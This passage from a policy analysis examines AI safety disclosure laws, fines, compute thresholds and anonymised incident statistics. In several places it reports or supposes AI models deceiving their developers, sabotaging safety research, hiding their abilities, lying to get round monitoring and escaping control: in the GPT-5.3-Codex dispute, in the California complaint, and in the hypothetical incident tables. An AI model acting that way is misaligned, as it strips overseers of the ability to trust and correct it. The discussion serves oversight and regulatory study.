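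The fine is a stronger deterrent for smaller companies. For a developer with revenue of $500 million, the lowest that counts as "large", the two weeks would be worth about $480,000 under the same assumptions. A $1 million fine would then outweigh the gain if the chance of being caught were above 48%.

The EU's maximum fine would deter the larger company if the chance of being fined were above about 3%. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, that chance would have to be about 32%. The Commission's power to fine these providers is still new, so there is little basis for guessing how severe its fines will be.

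Customers and investors could cost the developer far more than California could. US securities law forbids material misstatements in connection with the sale of shares, whether the company is private or listed. If the developer expected to lose customers as in the table, a 10% chance of paying investors about $140 million would cancel the rest of the gain. But investors would have to show that the false claim mattered to them, which is easier for a claim about a flagship product's release than for a detail of a biology test.

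This calculation leaves out employees and customers. Many employees would have to go along with the lie, and some would refuse or report it. Customers might also leave after a credible news story, without waiting for a court. A fine could still be useful as an official finding that the company lied, which might set off the larger losses.

The 10% chance of detection is the weakest of the assumptions, because the chance varies so much between statements. Anyone can compare a published framework with a published system card, but almost no outsider can compare a claimed test result with the company's records.

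### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Developers had apparently broken their own safety policies before SB 53 took effect. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI published a policy in August 2025 and violated it almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. From January 2026, a large developer that did the same could owe California a fine.

The first public allegation under the new law came within weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that this rating triggered a duty to have safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release (Nolan,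 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the wording "ambiguous" and says the company meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but the system card acknowledges that the company had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

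The same document contains evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. A US government testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on hard cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks. These results don't settle the question, because working for hours on a set task is quite different from secretly sabotaging a company's research. Midas argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

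OpenAI also described its monitoring of the model's internal use, which checked the model's actions only after the fact. The company wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If Midas read the policy correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting that it had not complied.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the policy did not look ambiguous to him. Midas added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

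An accusation of lying would be weak here, because OpenAI published its interpretation and the limits of its tests on the day it released the model. An accusation that OpenAI failed to follow its own policy is more serious, and the good-faith exception would not protect the company from it. A court would have to decide what the policy required.

### What has happened since February

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

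In September Midas made a second allegation. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which Midas says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied with SB 53.

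If a court counted every missing tier as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million. The larger hypothetical developer would still have gained more than that from releasing one model two weeks early.

California's first big case against OpenAI over its safety claims relies on older laws. In September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in its investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, according to ABC News (*California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

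The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models and of breaking its own internal policies. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so the state could still rely on a breach of SB 53.

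General laws against deception can be a bigger threat to developers than SB 53, even though their penalties per violation are lower. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled. In June, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under a law with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and a hundred violations at that rate would cost $1 million, as much as one violation of SB 53.

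The Californian complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure assessors would want. No court has tested this claim, and the complaint's introduction does not define losing control. Still, the number came out through an investigation, after a year in which the state's incident-reporting rules had made almost nothing public.

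The complaint also shows how hard it can be to prove that a statement is false. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If an Attorney General with subpoenas has this much trouble getting evidence, the 10% figure may be too high for a lie about a test that nobody outside the company saw.

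### Lies, omissions and honest mistakes

A penalty works best against a deliberate lie. If the imaginary developer knew that its pathogen study had exceeded the threshold but published the opposite, the statement would be false and the good-faith exception would not apply. But the state would have difficulty obtaining the study.

A developer can be fined for omitting something SB 53 requires, such as a summary of its results, because it has then failed to publish a compliant document. It normally cannot be fined for omitting what the act never required, such as the number of volunteers in the study, unless the omission makes a published statement misleading. For example, "The model stayed below our threshold" could be misleading if the developer tested the model only with safeguards switched on and then gave some customers a version without them. The duty to publish the tiers missing from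 OpenAI's system cards came from the company's own policy, and a company can remove such a promise by revising the policy.

Honest measurements can also be wrong. A developer may test carefully and still miss an ability that users discover a month later. SB 53's exception would normally protect the developer, as would the EU's requirement of intent or negligence. This is fair, because developers would otherwise have good reason to stop testing. But assessors should worry about these errors at least as much as about lies, since pre-release tests are so unreliable. If OpenAI's substitute tests missed long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's statement was wrong but not necessarily punishable.

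An assessor can treat a specific statement made under threat of a penalty as decent evidence of what the developer believed. The threat provides much less evidence that the belief was correct.

### Whether liability makes disclosures vaguer

SB 53 requires developers to follow a framework they write themselves, so the easiest way to avoid a violation is to promise less. Midas founder Tyler Johnston made a similar point to Forlini, that companies choose the rules and only have to follow those. A lawyer who had read about the missing risk tiers might well advise another developer not to promise them.

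OpenAI's response in February is a small example of this pressure. The company planned to rewrite the disputed passage to make clear that it required the safeguards in fewer situations. The new wording would be easier to enforce but would commit OpenAI to less than Midas and Calvin thought the old wording did.

The evidence from revised frameworks is mixed. Zhu's finding that most changes weakened or removed commitments fits this pattern, but some of those changes came before SB 53 took effect, and competition could explain them as well as liability could. Several companies also wrote fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. The good-faith exception should also reduce the pressure to hide uncertain results, because a developer can publish them with their margins of error and still be safe from a fine.

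Vague wording is nevertheless safer for a company than precise wording. In investor cases, American courts often treat general optimism as too vague to mislead anyone, and they would probably treat "we take biological risk seriously" the same way under SB 53. Listed companies still publish exact revenue figures because securities rules require them. Legislators who want precise safety results would likewise have to require specific figures, such as each group's score in an uplift study, and punish false ones.

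### California's auditor and verifier laws

Two laws that California Governor Newsom signed in 2026 could make false statements easier to discover. He describes AB 1405 as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", which can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk.

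The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) gives more detail about the bill as it stood in July. A new commission would publish standards for checking whether AI complies with state law, and write more demanding safety standards that only specially designated auditors could apply. Its members would include the Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board, or their representatives. An auditor could lose its registration for making material misrepresentations in a report, having a conflict of interest or keeping poor records.

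The threat of losing registration probably deters auditors more than SB 53's fine deters developers. A $1 million fine is small for a leading developer, but an auditor that could no longer work in California might lose most of its business, and it would be taking that risk to protect a single client's false claim. However, the client pays the auditor, and an auditor that depends on two or three large developers may be reluctant to offend any of them.

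Published standards could also help courts decide what is "reasonable under the circumstances". The July version of SB 813 did not make a developer liable solely for failing to meet a standard. But the Attorney General could argue that a developer who ignored a recognised test method had no reasonable basis for calling its model safe.

Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. The committee noted in July that California had not yet enacted any independent audit requirement for AI. The state's November recommendations would make independent testing and verification mandatory, but until legislators act on them, a developer with something to hide can decline an audit.

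The committee's analysis also quotes a proposal from Anthropic that would suit international assessors. An outside evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish its view on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with any of the report's main claims, including the overall level of risk. The evaluator could not reveal confidential details but could otherwise publish its concerns. Such a review could catch a badly designed test that the developer sincerely believed was sound, which fines for false statements are not meant to do.

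## Developers, models and uses that the laws leave out

Fines for false statements cannot improve evidence from developers that the law does not cover. The EU, the three US states and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models are subject to safety duties, and some also consider revenue, location or how the developer uses the model.

### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple estimate for some large language models:

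training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about 4 more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate should include only these active parameters.

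Two imaginary models show how far apart the thresholds are:

- 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's line of 10^25 but less than a fifth of California's.
- 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. This is above both lines.

A developer can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half their top speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 94 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them for that long would cost roughly $112 million.

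The formula covers only the main training run. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU adds the computing used to generate private training data. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. SB 53 does not specify a method or a margin of error, and a 30% error could put the trillion-parameter model below California's threshold.

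Outsiders have much less information. When developers do not publish the figures, the research group Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's own checks, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An assessor who relied on them could not tell whether the trillion-parameter model was above or below California's threshold.

The AI Office should have better figures, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the EU threshold, which can be before training ends. The notification includes the estimated compute to two significant figures. Article 52(6) of the AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet.

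### How many models each threshold catches

The best available counts come from Epoch AI, but they are old for such a fast-moving field. The table's projection is from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

| Training compute | Legal effect | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose AI model | At least 324 models in May 2025 |
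| 10^25 FLOP | The EU presumes systemic risk | 33 models from 12 developers by mid-2025, and 22 more that might qualify |
| 10^26 FLOP | Compute test in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea | About 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 |

Only two models on the mid-2025 list had an estimate above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 was at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI marks as speculative. Several others, including OpenAI's o3, had no numerical estimate. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that only a few models exceeded California's threshold. Brookings describes the law as applying to "only a handful of actors".

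These numbers are probably too low for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's central projection assumes that the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the ratio between the largest run and a fixed threshold grows tenfold every 18 months. Under this projection, more than 200 notable models would exceed 10^26 by 2030. The projection counts training runs, so several products built on the same base model count once.

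South Korea's safety duties may have applied to no developer at first. When the law took effect in January, the government believed that no model anywhere met the criteria, according to Jie (2026), *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. If Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3 is right, at least one model had met the compute criterion almost a year earlier. The government may have doubted such estimates, or thought the model did not meet one of the act's other two criteria, which concern a model's technology and likely impact. Developers have released much stronger models since January, so the government may no longer hold this view. But according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the government promised a grace period of at least a year with almost no investigations or fines, so the science ministry may still have few risk files.

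### Five developers under four laws

The table shows how the laws apply to five made-up developers. Four have the trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, and the open-weight developer has the 200-billion-parameter one.

| Developer | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US firm with revenue of $30 billion that sells its model worldwide | All duties for systemic risk | All duties | All duties | Safety duties, if the model also passes the tests of technology and impact |
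| US lab with revenue of $5 million that sells its model worldwide | All duties for systemic risk | Basic transparency report and incident reports | Basic transparency report and incident reports | Safety duties, on the same conditions |
| Open-weight developer with revenue of $1 billion whose model anyone can download | All duties for systemic risk | None | None | None |
| Chinese lab with customers only in China | None, unless a product sold in the EU contains the model | Unclear, but California could hardly enforce any | None | None, unless the model affects Korean users or the Korean market |
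| US firm with revenue of $2 billion that uses an unreleased model for its own research in California | Probably none | Framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports | None, unless it develops or runs the model in New York | Probably none |

The large firm and the low-revenue lab have equally powerful models, but California would get much less evidence from the lab, which does not have to publish a framework or summarise its tests for biological risk. The EU has no revenue test, so its AI Office would get that evidence from the lab.

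California counts affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a company is a large frontier developer, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the state uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab whose sales jumped from $100 million to $5 billion during 2026 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

In South Korea, the low-revenue lab might have duties but nobody in the country to carry them out. A foreign company needs a local representative, who can submit its safety results, only if it meets one of three size thresholds or has been fined for ignoring an order from the ministry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives the thresholds as total revenue of about $662 million, revenue from AI services of about $6.6 million, or a million daily Korean users. The privacy association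 IAPP complains that these thresholds exempt "all but the largest global tech giants".

If a European company builds a Chinese lab's model into an app and sells the app in the EU, the European Commission treats the lab as the model's provider, with the duties that entails, unless the lab has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If the lab has ruled that out, the European company becomes the provider and must document a model it did not train. It may not have the original test results, so the AI Office could receive much less informative documentation. Chinese officials would still have the lab's filings if the lab offered the model to the Chinese public.

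*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) limits New York's law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's SB 53 has no similar clause, but the state has little power over a company with no staff, property or customers there.

Whether EU law covers a firm with an unreleased model depends on what counts as "placing" the model on the market. Selling access or posting the weights online clearly counts. The European Commission also includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A firm that used its model to run customer accounts might therefore have all the duties for systemic risk. Using it only for research would probably not count, although the July intrusion at Hugging Face showed how uncertain the rules on unreleased models are. South Korea's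 law defines an AI developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so it seems not to cover a firm that provides its model to nobody.

### Exemptions for open models, research and governments

The EU exempts many open-source developers from keeping technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a European representative. They must still publish a summary of training content and have a copyright policy. To qualify, a developer must offer the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence that forbids commercial use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users does not qualify.

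This exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, so the open-weight developer in the table does not benefit from it. For exempt models below that level, the AI Office may have no documentation to request. Assessors can still test these models, since anyone can download them, but they would lack evidence about how the developer trained them and what it found in its own tests.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models developed and put into service only for scientific research. A university's model for studying proteins would qualify, but a commercial chatbot that scientists use would not. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, along with Empire AI, its research computing consortium. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, but few could pay for a training run at its threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

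The laws also leave out much of what governments do with AI. The European Union excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's act similarly excludes AI developed and used only for defence or security, according to Chambers. If a company sells a general-purpose model to both hospitals and an army, the model is not exclusively military, so the company still has duties in the EU. But its documentation might not cover a version it adapted for the army, perhaps with fewer safeguards.

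California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", but the state has no general military exemption. If a federal agency lawfully used a model in a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer would still be subject to SB 53, but its framework would not have to address the risk of such an attack. New York copied this clause. The UN panel cannot study military AI, so the exclusion would matter less to it than to an assessor with a broader remit. But national security covers more than the military, and the panel could reasonably want to know about intelligence agencies' use of AI to monitor civilians.

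SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and this exclusion matters more for biological weapons. It makes sense for a fact in a textbook, but it is less clear how it applies when a model gathers fifty facts from fifty papers and turns them into instructions that a novice can follow. A developer could argue that all the information was already public, while an assessor would want to know how much the combination helped.

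### Capable models with little training compute

Training compute is useful to legislators because developers can estimate it before a model is trained and tested. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The proxy is weakest when a small model is trained on a large model's outputs, or when a developer uses more compute to generate each answer.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent". Suppose the trillion-parameter model generates 1 trillion tokens of private training data. Producing text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer trains a student with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the new data, which uses another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth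 of California's.

The EU's total leaves out the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent, because providers don't have to count it. If the parent's compute counted, the student's total would be about 1.3 × 10^26, far above the EU's threshold and slightly above California's. One reason to leave it out is that one parent can have dozens of students, and some may be very weak. But a student can be nearly as capable as its parent at a particular dangerous task.

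New York's legislators originally tried to deal with this. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the first version of the state's law covered models with capabilities similar to a frontier model's if their computing cost more than $5 million. The student would probably have qualified, since it would cost about $9 million at the rental price used earlier. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law adopted California's definition of covered models instead, and the amended text has no clause on distillation.

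A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem a hundred times and choosing the best answer. Neither method adds to training compute, although the training that teaches a model to reason does count. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably all below 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, had no model among the 33 above that threshold, though Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 other models it examined were also above it.

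The European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California's SB 53 gives Cal OES no such power, and only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

But the EU compares each model with the most advanced ones of the time. If the student model matched the best models of 2025, the Commission might decide in 2027 that it was no longer among the most advanced, even though it could help someone grow a pathogen just as well as before. Providers of older models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can use the same comparison to argue that the extra duties should no longer apply to them. An assessor who studies dangerous capabilities needs evidence on every model past a fixed level of danger, including old and small ones.

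### Sparing small firms

The main argument for high thresholds is that paperwork costs a startup proportionally more than a large company. SB 53's findings call for a law that warns of risks from the most advanced models while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". According to the California Assembly, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups. Later amendments raised it to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope.

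This argument is stronger for the compute threshold than for the revenue test. A company that trains a small model for accountants should not have to write a plan for managing biological weapons risks, and regulators with few staff would learn little from it. But a company that can spend roughly $112 million on a single training run can probably afford to summarise its safety tests. The revenue test therefore mostly exempts well-funded labs that have not yet sold much.

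A lab with few sales has few users, which reduces only the harms that grow with the number of users. Thieves can steal a model's weights before it has any customers, and a model can escape its developer's control during testing. It would be better to keep exempting low-revenue labs from audits and frequent reports, but require them to publish their test results. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

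### Reviews of the thresholds

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider international standards, federal law, and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it. It must also consider how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

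The department can only make recommendations to the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the California Assembly reports that legislators replaced this power with the annual review.

The review could reduce the evidence available to assessors. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects more developers to cross the compute threshold over time and presents the review as the answer to this "scope creep". The act calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold as models grow. If the threshold rose to 10^27 FLOP, the law would no longer cover the trillion-parameter model, even though the model would be no safer. Epoch AI sees the same choice for any compute-based law, between raising the threshold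 and coping with a large number of models.

The Commission has more freedom because it can change the EU's threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the law in a yearly report from 2028. South Korea revised its decree in July 2026, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern procurement and support for startups and users, not compute.

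Other proposals would change what triggers a duty. Arnold and Llerena want laws to focus less on model releases and more on powerful models that the public cannot use, and to require periodic reports on them. They would also give officials narrow powers to adjust the reporting rules as risks change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make.

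A two-part rule would suit assessors better than a higher threshold. It could require every developer above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue, to publish its compute estimate and a short table of results from dangerous-capability tests, and require only the largest developers to produce frameworks and quarterly summaries. The publication requirement would also cover smaller models that matched a fixed score on those tests. The department must consider input from academics and others, so members of the UN panel could propose such a rule without access to confidential files.

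## Aggregated and anonymised statistics from regulators

High thresholds also make statistics harder to anonymise, because when a law covers only a handful of developers, even a statewide total can identify one of them. This problem affects the yearly summaries that California, New York and Illinois will compile from confidential reports. Assessors can use these summaries without a sharing clause, and they may be the only part of the states' files that everyone can read.

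### California's two yearly reports

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees, who assess or manage the risk of such incidents at frontier developers. Both offices send their reports to the Legislature and the Governor. They must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, and anything that another law forbids them to reveal. The Attorney General must also protect employees' confidentiality.

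The act does not define "anonymized", so it is unclear whether Cal OES could name a developer whose incident is already public. CalMatters (2025) expects that the public will not learn which models were involved.

The act also does not require either office to publish its report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed that the Attorney General publish one summary of incidents and whistleblower reports, but the final text only requires the two offices to send their reports to the Legislature and the Governor. Publication still seems likely, because the Public Records Act exemption covers the underlying reports but not the yearly ones.

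Neither report is due yet. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks what Cal OES must submit to the Legislature, gave 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and showed no filing. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed no AI incident report either.

In their reports, Cal OES will count incidents, while the Attorney General will count employees' claims that a developer poses a serious danger or has violated SB 53. Three colleagues might report the same problem, and some claims will be mistaken. Both offices will count what they have reviewed since their previous report, which may differ from what happened that year. Cal OES has no deadline for its reviews, so an incident from November 2026 might first appear in the report due in January 2028.

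### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's first report is due on 1 January 2028. The New York State Senate's amended text has the same exclusions as SB 53 but lets the office add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could explain what caused incidents as well as count them. Its report goes to the governor, the party leaders in both houses and senior members of two technology committees. Illinois's first report is due on 1 January 2029, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which describes all three states' reports as public.

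An assessor can't add the three states' counts together, because a developer may have to report the same incident to all of them. If each state reports four incidents, the true total could be from four to twelve. Differences between the counts could also reveal which developer reported an incident. If California counted four incidents and New York three, the missing one might involve a model that nobody develops or uses in New York, which would leave few developers it could have come from. It might also still be waiting for review in New York.

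The EU AI Act does not appear to require the AI Office to publish statistics on serious incidents involving general-purpose models. The office could probably publish them anyway, since Article 78 protects confidential information, which aggregate figures need not reveal. An EU summary could be the most informative, because signatories of the Code of Practice must analyse the root cause of each incident.

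### Six developers and four incidents

Suppose that SB 53 covers six developers, A to F, and that Cal OES reviews four incidents in a year. One has already been in the news: developer A's model, which was running a customer's laboratory equipment, escaped its operator's control and injured a technician. Cal OES publishes this table:

| Kind of incident | During internal use | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
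| Deception of the developer | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Loss of control causing injury | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Anyone who follows the news will recognise the laboratory accident. They also learn that the other three incidents all involved models deceiving their own developers during internal use, which is useful to know even without the developers' names. They cannot tell from the table alone which developers were responsible, because three incidents can be divided among six developers in 56 ways.

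This could change if Cal OES added a sentence saying that no developer had more than one incident. Readers could then rule out A for the other three incidents, so three of the remaining five developers must have had one each. A reader with no other information would put the chance for each of the five at 60%.

If Cal OES instead wrote that two developers had reported incidents, the summary could reveal exactly what A had reported. Suppose the other developer, B, had reported one case of deception. B would know that all the other incidents were A's, including two cases of deception that A had reported in confidence.

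### Cell-size and dominance rules

Statistical offices face the same problem when one or two companies account for most of an industry. They commonly use two rules to decide which numbers are safe to publish. A cell-size rule blocks any number that comes from too few contributors, often fewer than three. A dominance rule blocks a number if the largest contributor, or the largest few, account for too much of it. The limits vary, but an office might withhold a total if one company accounts for more than 70% of it.

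If A had three of the four incidents and B had one, even the total would fail both rules, because it comes from only two developers and A's share is 75%.

The total would pass if four different developers had one incident each. The deception row would also pass, with three developers and a largest share of 33%, but the injury row would fail because it covers only developer A. Leaving only that row blank would not help, since a reader could work out the missing figure by subtracting the three deception incidents from the total of four. Cal OES would have to hide the deception row as well, so the assessor would see only the total.

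Even this number could be revealing, because if readers knew that Cal OES required three contributors, they could infer that at least two developers besides A had reported an incident.

SB 53 does not require Cal OES to use either rule, and strict limits would make little sense for an accident that newspapers have already covered. The office could better protect the other developers by combining several years of data. Twelve incidents from five developers are easier to break down by type than four incidents from two, but assessors would have to wait longer for the figures.

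### Adding random noise

An office can also add a small random error to each number before publishing it, as the US Census Bureau did with many figures from the 2020 census. A common method draws the errors from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most likely and large ones quickly become rare. The distribution has a scale that sets the typical size of the error:

standard deviation = √2 × scale

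With a scale of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4. If the true count is 4 and the office rounds the result, it will publish 4 about 39% of the time and 3 or 5 about 38% of the time. The published count will be off by two or more about 22% of the time.

Developer B could then no longer work out A's incidents by subtraction, because the published total might be wrong. One extra incident changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most 2.7, so a reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular incident had happened could become at most 73% sure of it.

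This protects a single incident much better than it protects a company. If A had three incidents, they could together change the probability by a factor of about 20, and the same reader could become 95% sure that they had happened. To protect all three as well as it now protects one, the office would need a scale of 3, which would raise the standard deviation to about 4.2, more than the count itself.

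An error of 1.4 hardly matters in a count of 4,000, but it is 35% of a count of 4. Comparing two years adds a second error, so an apparent rise from 4 to 6 could easily be noise. If a year had no incidents, Cal OES would still have about a 30% chance of publishing a count of one or more. It would do better to publish an exact total with few breakdowns.

### What a count can support

Even an exact count of four is weak evidence of how often incidents happen. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, four in one year is consistent with a long-run average of between about one and ten a year.

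An assessor would also need to know how much AI systems are used. If incidents doubled from four to eight while AI agents worked ten times as many hours, incidents per hour would have fallen by 80%. SB 53 does not require developers to include this information in their incident reports.

Changes in the definition can create false trends. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered stolen weights and deception more broadly than the final act, and included losses of control that only damaged property. The two versions would treat these four imaginary events very differently:

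| Event | July 2025 version | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Counts | Does not count |
| A model escapes control and deletes a customer's valuable data | Counts | Does not count |
| A model lies to get round monitoring, with little effect on catastrophic risk | Counts | Does not count |
| A model escapes control and injures someone | Counts | Counts |

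The count for the same year would be four under one version and one under the other. If legislators widen the definition in 2027, as the state's November recommendations propose, the count could rise sharply even if AI has not become more dangerous. It could also fall if developers choose to report to a federal agency instead.

The first Californian report may well count zero incidents. The Governor of California's November announcement mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but most or all of these seem to fall below the act's threshold. A zero could also mean that developers noticed no incidents or did not report those they noticed. Shortly before the act took effect, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents.

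An assessor should not cite a count of zero as evidence that nothing serious happened. Even one confirmed case of deception would be much stronger evidence than a zero.

### Crash reports from automated vehicles

US road-safety officials release much more detail about automated vehicles. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It publishes each report as a row in a spreadsheet, with the company's name, the vehicle, the month, the city, the speed before the crash and the worst injury.

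Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. The rest of the crash's entry stays public, so readers can see that it happened and which details are missing.

Few companies operate driverless cars, but NHTSA publishes their names, so it largely avoids the small-number problem. Researchers can remove duplicates when two companies report the same crash, and compare entries with news stories or police records. Outside evidence matters because companies can file misleading reports. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

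The crash data are still hard to compare between companies and over time. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. But Tesla had many of these cars on the road, and the cars sent crash data to the company automatically, so it learned of crashes that other manufacturers could miss. NHTSA warned that the figures did not account for miles driven. Waymo now publishes its driverless mileage, which lets researchers calculate crash rates for its cars. In June 2025, NHTSA changed which crashes companies must report, so earlier and later totals are not fully comparable.

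AI incidents would be harder to publish this way. A crash on a public road usually has witnesses, while a model that deceives its developer may leave evidence only on the developer's servers. If publicity made developers less willing to report, outsiders might never learn of such incidents. A detailed account could also help someone get round the same safeguards. Publishing short, redacted entries after a year's delay would reduce both problems, but the Legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 first, because the act requires Cal OES to aggregate the information as well as anonymise it.

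### Fields that would make AI statistics useful

A good yearly report could combine a few statewide totals with a limited amount of information about each incident.

| Field | How it would help an assessor |
|---|---|
| Number of developers covered, and how many confirmed that they had no incidents | Distinguishes a reported zero from silence |
| Definition in force and number of reports awaiting review | Helps to identify false trends |
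| Total hours of AI agent activity, in broad bands | Allows a rough incident rate |
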